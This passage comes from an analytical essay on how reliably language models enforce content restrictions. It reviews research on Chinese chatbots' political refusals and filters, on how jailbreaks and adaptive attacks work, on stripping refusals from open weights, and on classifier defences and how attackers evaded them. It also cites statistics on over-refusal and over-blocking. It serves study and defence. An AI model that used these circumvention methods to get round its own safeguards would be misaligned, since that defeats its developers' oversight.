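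If ordinary software already computes the right distinction, an engineer can add it to the rule's condition. Here, the models could draw the distinction when asked, but their refusals didn't consistently follow it. The companies may not have wanted the refusals to follow it, since a broad refusal is safer for the provider.

### Refusals that don't look like refusals

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62.2 to 18.4 percentage points. This was partly because the models often deflected in Chinese, giving heavily qualified help or steering the user towards official channels without openly declining. Such answers made up 23% of political responses in Chinese and 2% in English. When the researchers counted them as failures to help, the difference in Chinese rose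 to 32.3 points, still about half the difference in English. An inspector who tested these models only in English, or counted only open refusals, would misjudge what they withhold.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), found that models also gave false answers instead of refusing. They asked nine models from 2023 and early 2025 a set of 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in up to 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

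DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the models from outside China. Some answers disputed the question, as when a Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when an account of internet censorship didn't mention the Great Firewall. One model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

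These errors are hard to interpret. A model may give a false answer because its developers trained it to avoid the subject, because censorship had removed the subject from its training data, or because it made an ordinary mistake. BaiChuan, which refused most often, was completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time, no more than some foreign models. The measurements are also rough. Pan and Xu identified refusals mainly by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This written rule agreed with human and machine judgements a little over 90% of the time, and their measure of accuracy agreed with human judgements 83% of the time.

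### What caused the refusals

Neither study shows that Chinese regulation caused these patterns, and both warn against that conclusion. Companies in China and the United States differ in their training data, methods and commercial aims as well as in the laws they must obey. Pan and Xu do have some evidence that regulation played a part. The differences between Chinese and foreign models were much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that technical quality isn't the whole explanation. Of the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect, though its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate equally well.

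The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China or involved organising, although both effects were weaker than in the Chinese models. Chinese law seems an unlikely reason for an American company to train its model this way. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' extra refusals were more concentrated in politics, but with only eight models the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

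A model can even acquire a restriction that nobody decided to put there. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared popular models' answers to the same questions in the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Asked about the Uyghurs, an ethnic minority in north-west China, ChatGPT described camps and genocide in traditional characters. In simplified characters, it mentioned only "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The paper attributes such differences to training text that had already passed through Chinese censorship. It found that Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training, contained material from 325 of the 326 websites it checked that follow Chinese censorship rules.

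How a provider corrects a mistaken refusal depends on whether a filter or the model caused it. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the companies' content filters as refusals, so some of the refusals in their experiment may have come from software outside the model, where an engineer could look for the fault. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing, and it refused. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the cause. If a filter blocked the question, DeepSeek's engineers could check the filter. If the model itself refused, they would have to reword the question repeatedly, leaving out the inscriptions in one version and the name of the place in another, until they had a better guess about the cause.

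## How jailbreaks and altered weights remove a restriction

A jailbreak is an input that someone words so that a model gives what its developer trained it to refuse. It is one of four ways in which the memorial chatbot could break its rule, and each needs a different repair:

- In a chance failure, a user asks about the memorial in plain words, and the random choice of tokens happens to lead to an answer. The next person to ask the same question will probably get a refusal.
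- In a jailbreak, a user who expects a refusal chooses words that make one unlikely. Anyone who copies the wording can probably get the same result.
- In a prompt injection, the words that defeat the rule come from a third party, perhaps in a web page that the chatbot's search returns, and the user may have asked about something else.
- When someone alters the weights of a downloaded copy, that copy loses its tendency to refuse, and everyone who uses it can ask in plain words.

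A jailbreak differs from an innocent rewording only in the user's purpose. A tourist who asks which museum in Hong Kong remembers the students of 1989 may get the same forbidden answer as someone who chose that wording to avoid a refusal, and the company's logs may look identical. Researchers avoid this problem by running the attacks themselves. They report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack obtained the forbidden content. Some calculate it from all the requests they tried and others from only those the model first refused, which can give a very different figure.

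People evade content rules in ordinary software too. Someone could get a message past WeChat's list of blocked phrases by misspelling a phrase. But that person already had the content and only wanted to pass it on, whereas a jailbreak can get a language model to write something the user doesn't know. Adding text also couldn't get a listed phrase through on WeChat, because the server dropped any message containing one, whatever else it said. In a language model, every token of the input can affect the probability of a refusal, so adding text can make a refusal less likely.

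### Why rewording works

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work and supported each by using it to design new jailbreaks. The first is that developers train a model towards goals that can conflict, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An input that strongly favours another goal can make it outweigh refusal, even if the refusal training covered the subject well.

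The earlier example of three opening tokens shows how. "Sorry" scored 2, "The" scored 1 and "In" scored 0, so at temperature 1 the reply opened with "Sorry" 66.5% of the time. Suppose a different wording raises the score of "The" from 1 to 3 and leaves the other two alone. Then

$$P(\text{Sorry}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^3 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{28.48} \approx 25.9\%$$

The score of "Sorry" is the same as before, but about three-quarters of the replies now open with something else.

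The second cause is that refusal training covers fewer kinds of text than the model understands. A model learns language from trillions of tokens in many languages and formats, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request written in a form that refusal training didn't cover. This fits Lu and colleagues' account of refusals, in which a model generalizes a refusal from a training example only to requests it treats as similar. The model may not treat two requests as similar even when they mean the same thing to a reader.

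A third explanation comes from a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which found that post-training changed the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens much more than those of later ones. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually continue as a refusal because such sentences tend to continue that way, but a reply that has begun to help will usually go on helping because post-training did little to change the later tokens. The researchers made models more robust by training them on answers that start harmfully and then change into refusals.

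Providers have since replaced the models tested in these early papers, but researchers still use the explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the first two explanations and tests the second by combining attacks that a model resists individually. The combination should be less similar to anything in the refusal training than each attack is alone, and the paper reports support for this.

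### What newer models resist

Many current models resist the older kinds of jailbreak but are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which a program uses each refusal to adjust its next attempt. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models against both on a scale where 100 is the most robust. The table shows some of its results.

| Model | Direct jailbreaks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.0 |
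| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 11.1 |

Gemini 3 looks nearly as safe as Claude in the first column alone. The most likely explanation for the gap is that developers have trained their models against well-known jailbreaks, which helps less against an attacker who searches for remaining weaknesses.

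The same pattern appears in newer models. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Automatic scoring can mistake a useless answer for a success, so three other models rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

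Developers seem able to reduce the weakness from mismatched training by adding more examples, but they can't write one for every possible wording, and a program that searches for gaps needs only one to get past the restriction.

### A search for ways around political refusals

Liu and colleagues, whose work on refusals about China appears above, also tested how well political refusals held up against an automated search for rewordings. They used a separate set of 144 political requests in English, Chinese and French. When a model refused a request, a program generated rewordings intended to preserve its meaning. The program used the scores of earlier attempts to choose each new one, and stopped after at most 64 attempts.

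A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10 against the original request, and only a 10 counted as success. The researchers' main measure was the share of refused requests for which the search obtained the content. If $Z_i$ is 1 when the model refuses request $i$ as written and 0 otherwise, and $A_i$ is 1 when the search succeeds and 0 otherwise, the rate is

$$\text{conditional success rate} = \frac{\sum_i Z_i A_i}{\sum_i Z_i}$$

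In English, the search overcame 74.5% of the refusals by the four Chinese-developed models. The table ranks the models by their English results, and a higher figure means weaker refusals.

| Model | Developed in | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 87.5% | 26.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | US | 81.4% | 73.9% | 91.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 73.6% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| Doubao | China | 69.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |
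| Qwen3.8 Max | China | 67.6% | 50.7% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 63.6% | 70.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 15.6% | 34.6% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 8.3% | 17.6% | 31.9% |
| All four Chinese models | China | 74.5% | 60.2% | 65.9% |
| All four American models | US | 40.7% | 48.0% | 52.1% |

How often a model refused barely predicted how well its refusals held up. In a related test with 58 political requests, Doubao refused 96.6% and Claude 87.9%, yet the search overcame more than two-thirds of Doubao's refusals in English and only one in twelve of Claude's. A model's country of origin doesn't explain the results well either, since GPT-4o did worse in English than three of the four Chinese models. The effect of the request's language varied by model. Claude's refusals were about four times as likely to fail in Chinese as in English, while DeepSeek's held up best in French.

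Liu and colleagues describe Claude and Gemini as the only models that were both strict and robust. The claim about Gemini depends on their measure of strictness, which counted every answer as strict unless the judge scored it as fulfilling the request. Gemini openly refused only 20.7% of the 58 requests in the related test.

The conditional rate, which is the share of refused requests that an attack overcomes, can mislead because it leaves out the requests a model answers without an attack. If one model refuses 90 of 100 requests and an attack overcomes 60 of those refusals, its conditional rate is 67%. If another model refuses only the 20 worst requests and the attack overcomes three, its rate is 15%, so it looks more robust. But an attacker gets 70 answers from the first model and 83 from the second, because the second refuses so few requests to begin with.

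Chance also complicates the results. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but Doubao and Kimi don't accept a temperature setting. If a refused request had a 1% chance of success per attempt, whatever the wording, 64 independent attempts would succeed at least once 47% of the time. The measure compares the whole search with a single answer to the original wording, so it can't distinguish the effect of rewording from the effect of repeated attempts. The difference hardly matters to a provider, since a real user can also keep trying.

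Liu and colleagues call the attack results preliminary. They add that a search with limited attempts can only underestimate what an attacker with unlimited attempts would obtain. This holds as long as the judge's scores are right. They also warn against reading the figures as estimates of what real users would get.

The content of the requests is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in China's rules. The core 96 of the 144 requests ask for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging elections, persecuting an ethnic group or suppressing opposition, which a company in any country might want to refuse. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how easily a user can obtain facts that Chinese censors suppress, and refusals on those subjects may be firmer or weaker.

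A government might also accept failures on this scale. Liu and colleagues cite Roberts (2018), who argued that censorship in China works largely through friction. It makes information harder to reach, which deters most people, though determined ones still find it. A model that refuses until the user has reworded a request dozens of times may have the same effect. This is a good reason to think that leaky restrictions can be useful to a censor, but the provider still can't promise there will be no violations.

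### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that evaluates advanced AI, works with leading companies to attack their safeguards and has tried to measure how much effort this takes. In December 2025, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests to the same model. The answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

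Some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. In two tests on models released six months apart, experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would produce answers about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and an already public weakness for the earlier model, but more than seven hours and a new method for the later one. AISI attributes the change to better refusal training, monitoring by separate programs, and companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

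Such progress was limited to certain systems and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness in AISI's data, and the institute concluded that robustness depended mainly on how much effort a company put into its defences.

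The report also suggests that restrictions may be easier to defend on subjects with few legitimate uses, because a company can block more requests without harming ordinary users. By that reasoning, restrictions on political content should be among the hardest to defend. Students, journalists and officials have legitimate questions about protests and elections, and a provider that blocked everything similar to a forbidden request would block many of those questions too.

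Tests from 2026 show a wider gap between the best and worst systems. In the week of 13 July, the research organisation FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks on questions about weapons and cyberattacks. According to its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When experts directed the search, the totals rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The same tests found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

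That last result is the best evidence against a strong reading of P4, that anyone can get around any model's restrictions. FAR.AI itself says the result is no guarantee, since the tests covered only a sample of common attacks. A month earlier, AI4I's adaptive attacks had obtained some harmful answers from Fable 5, though getting answers to individual requests is easier than finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI had also introduced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The evidence supports P4 as stated, because users can still word requests so that the model doesn't refuse, but for a few models and subjects this now takes considerable skill or computing time.

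Jailbreaks also make it harder for a provider to promise a failure rate. A provider can estimate how often chance failures occur by sampling ordinary questions, but the frequency of jailbreaks depends on how many people try and whether somebody has published a wording that works. Once a wording is published, other users can copy it in seconds, even if it took an expert seven hours to find.

### Tests of Chinese models

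The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they were less secure than American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that the models gave harmful answers in response to publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI ran the weights on its own computers rather than through DeepSeek's service, so the results describe the models without any filters the company runs around them.

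CAISI isn't neutral in the commercial competition between the two countries, since it belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when the results came out. But independent researchers later found similar weaknesses in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by FAR.AI in May, reports that attackers with little skill succeeded in 98 to 100% of attempts in every area tested (weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism). One public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one, so the company had apparently not trained the new model against an attack that anyone could find.

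In September 2026 Mint reported that Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, claimed to have jailbroken two models from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, in July. Mindgard said the models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered further ideas. Mindgard, which has a commercial interest in such findings, did not establish whether any of the information would work. Moonshot said it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard.

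Chinese models are not always easy to jailbreak. In aiXamine, Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 overall, ahead of Claude-4.5. But Liu and colleagues' search overcame two-thirds of the English refusals by Alibaba's later Qwen3.8 Max. The two results can both be right, because the models, requests and attacks all differed. A provider can train its model well against requests for weapons without making its political refusals hard to overcome, or the reverse.

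A user may be able to avoid a restriction just by changing language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. NIST describes the model as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This may be deliberate, since Moonshot has little reason to apply Chinese content rules to foreign users. But a mainland user who reads English could get the same less censored answers, unless the service around the model blocks them. Switching to English wouldn't work for every request, since the later Kimi K2.6 refused most of Liu and colleagues' political requests about China in English too.

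### Removing refusals from the weights

A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the provider may be able to train the next version to resist it. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can change the model itself. They can retrain it on helpful answers to requests it used to decline, which works by the same mechanism as the training that taught it to refuse. Researchers can also suppress refusals by editing the weights directly, as the work on refusal directions suggests.

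Neither method needs the resources of a large laboratory. AISI says basic techniques can "cheaply remove trained-in refusal behaviour" from open-weight models. Whoever runs a copy of such a model can also switch off any monitoring program that came with it, and the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. According to Davies, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

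In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained the published weights of DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that Chinese services censor. It released the result as R1 1776 for anyone to download, and said that the model reasoned as well as before. Users of R1 1776 don't need a jailbreak to ask about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's own chatbot did not change, and its filters still applied to all its users.

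Liu and colleagues point out that a content restriction on the provider's servers applies only to the provider's service, whereas one in the model's weights is copied along with the model. A developer in Europe who builds a product on a Chinese model may therefore import some of its political refusals without meaning to. But the developer can remove them, which users of DeepSeek's chatbot can't do.

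Closed models aren't completely safe from this, because some companies let customers retrain a model on the company's servers without giving them the weights. AISI warns that such access can create weaknesses that are hard to repair. A provider can avoid the problem by not offering the service, or check the training examples that customers send.

Ordinary software has much the same weakness. If WeChat's owner had published the program that ran on its servers, anyone could have deleted the list and run an unrestricted copy. Open weights are easy to alter mainly because people have their own copy, which doesn't by itself show that language models are harder to control than other programs.

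The publisher of an electronic encyclopedia can make a copy that is safe for others to alter by deleting the article on the memorial before release. No change to the code will then bring the article back. A language model has no separate article to delete, because what it learned about the memorial is spread through its weights. Post-training makes the model less likely to talk about the memorial, but the knowledge remains. According to O'Brien, refusal training suppresses unsafe knowledge without removing it, so retraining can bring it out again.

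### Leaving the knowledge out

The nearest equivalent of deleting the article is to leave the subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They wanted an open-weight model that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons, so they filtered text on certain areas of biology out of the training data and trained models on the rest.

The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but did as well as unfiltered models on general tests. When the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in, the filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text. UK AISI, which took part in the study, says that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such retraining as defences that developers add after the initial training.

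This result is much better than the one Ji and colleagues cited in 2023 for filtering out harmful text, and the choice of subject may explain some of the difference. Advanced biology is a narrow field with its own vocabulary, and a model doesn't need it in most conversations, while harmful language appears in all kinds of text.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models' accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, while their useful abilities survived. However, the models kept much of what the filtering was supposed to remove.

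Filtering training data has another advantage over refusal training. EleutherAI argues in its *Deep Ignorance* post that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when people use a model through interfaces that its developer monitors. A model trained on filtered data could in principle lack that knowledge no matter whose computer it runs on.

Later research on biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences, has made this look less secure. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (retraining). *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that genome models could sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly, for instance by generalising from one species to another in the same genus. These results show that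 removing a subject from the data doesn't always keep it out of the model, because related material may contain much of the same information. They don't overturn *Deep Ignorance*, since biological models differ from chatbots.

A simpler way to undo filtering is to train the model on the data its developer left out, which GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes is possible if those data are public and the weights are open. The article concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them outright.

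### Why political subjects are harder to filter

This objection is stronger for political facts than for biology. A model needs a lot of connected technical knowledge to be useful for building a weapon, and Deep Ignorance suggests that restoring it takes a great deal of training. What happened on June 4, 1989 takes a few pages to explain, and accounts are freely available outside China in many languages. A company like Perplexity could probably restore the main facts with far fewer than 300 million tokens, but none of these studies tested political content, so the actual number is unknown.

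A user may not need to retrain the model. A chatbot with web search receives pages as part of its input and can summarise events that were not in its training data. A user can also paste in an article about the memorial and ask for a translation. Filtering the training data prevents neither, because the model only needs to understand the language.

Much of what content rules prohibit draws on general knowledge and skills rather than on a particular fact that a developer could remove. A model that can write a persuasive essay and knows how pensions work can write an essay attacking the government's pension plan. To make the model incapable of this, the developer would have to remove its knowledge of pensions or its ability to argue, and both have many permitted uses. The same is true of the requests for help with petitions and sit-ins that Liu and colleagues used, since organising a petition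 takes much the same skills as organising a school fair.

Even where a subject is narrow enough to remove, a model that knows nothing about it may invent an answer instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist, though Pan and Xu couldn't establish whether missing training data caused the error. A rule that also requires accurate content would forbid such an answer.

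A model that lacks information about a forbidden subject is also worse at detecting it. If the memorial chatbot had no information about what happened in 1989, it would have no basis for refusing a question that mentioned only the students and the square, or a request to improve the style of an eyewitness account. To refuse such requests reliably, the model needs enough information about the forbidden events to recognise them, and a jailbreak or a change to the weights may then get it to reveal that information.

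## Filters placed around the model

A provider that can't rely on the model's refusals can still check its input and output. According to P5, these filters don't fully restore what P1 attributes to ordinary software. A list of forbidden phrases like WeChat's would do so if it caught every lapse and nothing else.

### One request, step by step

In the slides for their study of Chinese chatbots, Ablove and colleagues follow the request "Tell me about mass surveillance in China" through Qwen. The input filter let the request through, and the service searched the web. The results included pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*. The model began an answer that cited these pages and described monitoring in Xinjiang and cameras in Chinese cities. The output filter stopped the answer mid-sentence, and a content security warning replaced it.

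An input filter can check the whole question before the model runs, and looking up phrases in a list takes almost no time. But the filter has to allow or block the question without knowing what the answer will say. The answer to a question about surveillance in China could read like a government press release or like a Human Rights Watch report.

A search filter can check the retrieved pages before the model uses them. Ablove and colleagues saw no sign of one in Qwen, but Kimi stopped 121 exchanges at this stage. Providers have reason to check search results, because seven of the 33 sites that came up most often, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, are inaccessible in mainland China. Among questions that passed the input filter, DeepSeek answered 22% when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped the search. The retrieved pages may have led the model to write forbidden content,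 or DeepSeek may have searched mostly when the subject was sensitive. The pattern was weaker in Kimi and reversed in Qwen.

### Checking an answer before it is finished

Only the output filter checks the text the user is about to read, but it receives that text one token at a time. Suppose the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 400 tokens. The filter can check the complete text if it waits for the whole answer, but the user then looks at a blank screen for eight seconds. Passing each token on immediately avoids the wait, but the user may read a forbidden sentence before the filter detects it. Holding back the latest 50 tokens is a compromise that delays the answer by one second.

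Many output filters compute a new score after every token and stop the answer as soon as a score reaches a threshold. If $s_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens and $\theta$ is the threshold, the answer stops at

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \min\{\,t : s_t \ge \theta\,\}$$

A low threshold catches more forbidden answers, and sooner, but it also stops more permitted ones. Two answers to the tourist's question about museums might both open with "Several museums in Hong Kong cover the city's history, and one of them", then go on to describe a maritime museum in one case and the June 4 memorial in the other. Until the two texts differ, the filter must give them the same score. If it stops both, it blocks a permitted answer about the maritime museum, but if it lets both continue, the name of the memorial may reach the screen before the filter reacts. A better filter can't solve this, because the model hasn't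 yet written the words that distinguish the answers. The provider has to either hold the text back until more of it is written or decide without knowing how the answer will continue.

DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi prioritised speed by sending text as the model generated it and removing it if the filter flagged it. In DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that reached the user's device before a block was on average almost as long as a complete answer.

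### How consistently five services blocked

Ablove and colleagues presented their study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026, but the measurements date from March 2025. They asked every service 240 questions, counting each language version separately. The table shows how many of these each service's filters blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
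|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions and Doubao blocked 6%, although both are subject to the same Chinese law. The law evidently leaves each company a lot of discretion over what its filter blocks.

The models rarely refused outright. The researchers counted only 57 short refusals written by the models, and the 11 from Doubao are too few to explain why it had fewer blocks. The filters of Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek alone blocked 1,118 exchanges, so most of the visible censorship in these services came from filters. The count of refusals leaves out answers that followed the official line without refusing. In one such answer, Qwen described the dismissal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a routine change of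 post, though its other four answers to the same question gave the reported reasons for his dismissal.

The input filters were almost perfectly consistent. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input once, it did so in all five runs. (Baidu-Chat blocked only one exchange at the input, and did its other early blocking while preparing a search.) The models' own refusals were much less consistent. If a model refused a question once, it did so in only about three of the five runs. Every question that an input filter blocked contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block by itself, as in WeChat.

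A consistent filter can still treat equivalent questions differently. Qwen's input filter blocked two English questions about disputed sovereignty, but the service usually gave full answers to the Chinese versions. Kimi's input filter blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in simplified characters but not in traditional ones.

Output blocking varied far more. Output filters blocked 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of them (8%) in all five runs. (The total is higher than 240 because the researchers counted each service separately.) The filters may still have been consistent, because the model could write a different answer each time, and a filter that applied the same condition to every answer would block some and pass others. In some runs, another filter may have stopped the exchange before there was any answer to check. The 8% figure therefore doesn't measure how much forbidden text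 got through, but it does show that a single test of a question is weak evidence of what the next user will see.

"Who is the leader of China?" was among the questions the services blocked most reliably. DeepSeek's output filter stopped the answer in at least four of the five runs in each language, apparently because a correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping. Chinese state media print that name every day, so this is a clear case of over-blocking. A filter that reacts to the name will block basic facts about Xi as well as insults.

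For every blocked question, the researchers also found a rewording that got past the filters and drew a relevant answer. They tested the services from outside mainland China. Users inside it may see something different, although input filtering was just as consistent in trials in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

### A newer measurement

All five services have changed since then, and more recent evidence on filters comes from a test of how well models read company accounts. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports, such as how fast revenue had grown, and supplied relevant passages from the report with each question. The eight models from Chinese companies refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), while models from outside China never refused.

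Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned distiller whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Zhipu's GLM 5 refused questions about the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong disrupted its business. The questions were purely financial, so the refusals seem to have depended on words in the reports.

The best evidence that filters caused such refusals comes from Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own interface rejected 20 questions as "high risk", but Kimi answered all 20 when Spörer sent the same requests through a reseller. Six of the rejected questions were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

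The numbers are small, and financial questions aren't a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. But almost all of these blocks were mistakes, and they show that over-blocking continued after the NDSS study. The results also complicate any test of a Chinese model, because an inspector who used the reseller would have concluded that Kimi had no filter.

### Filters that learn from examples

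A list can't distinguish a speech by Xi from an attack on him, but a classifier might, because it is a program trained on examples to sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic developed to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

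The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted categories in plain language. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests in each category, with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add a large collection of ordinary harmless text and train a language model on all of it to recognise the restricted categories. One classifier trained this way checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as it appears, estimating after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful.

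One test used kinds of jailbreak that were missing from the training data, and included only attempts that had worked on a model without refusal training. Of these attempts, 86% succeeded against a Claude model that had only its refusal training. Anthropic puts the figure at 4.4% with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing needed by 23.7%.

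An earlier prototype shows the result of designing a filter only to catch violations. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No single jailbreak produced answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot. The later version refused far less, partly because the developers greatly expanded the list of permitted categories.

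One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug in the ordinary software around the output classifier. After the classifier had correctly flagged an answer, the service could still send up to 128 more tokens.

### What attackers still found

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. Some requests and answers looked harmless separately, and their meaning became clear only when read together. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request.

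This used 50% more computing than the older design, so the developers added a first stage that needs little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the activations the model already produces as it writes. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The developers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word in a harmless answer is less likely to cause a block.

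The table compares the four designs. A "serious jailbreak" here is one that got more than five of eight forbidden answers with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
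| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running one of its large models. The evidence that the system is also more robust is weaker than it looks. If the final design were no better than the two-stage design without a probe, attackers would find about 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none nearly half the time. Even if it were no better than the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different questions and rewards.

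Outside Anthropic's paid programme, expert attackers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report that UK AISI's automated method also produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks below an estimated cost of $14,000 for Claude Fable 5, which classifiers protect.

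### Paying for caution with over-blocking

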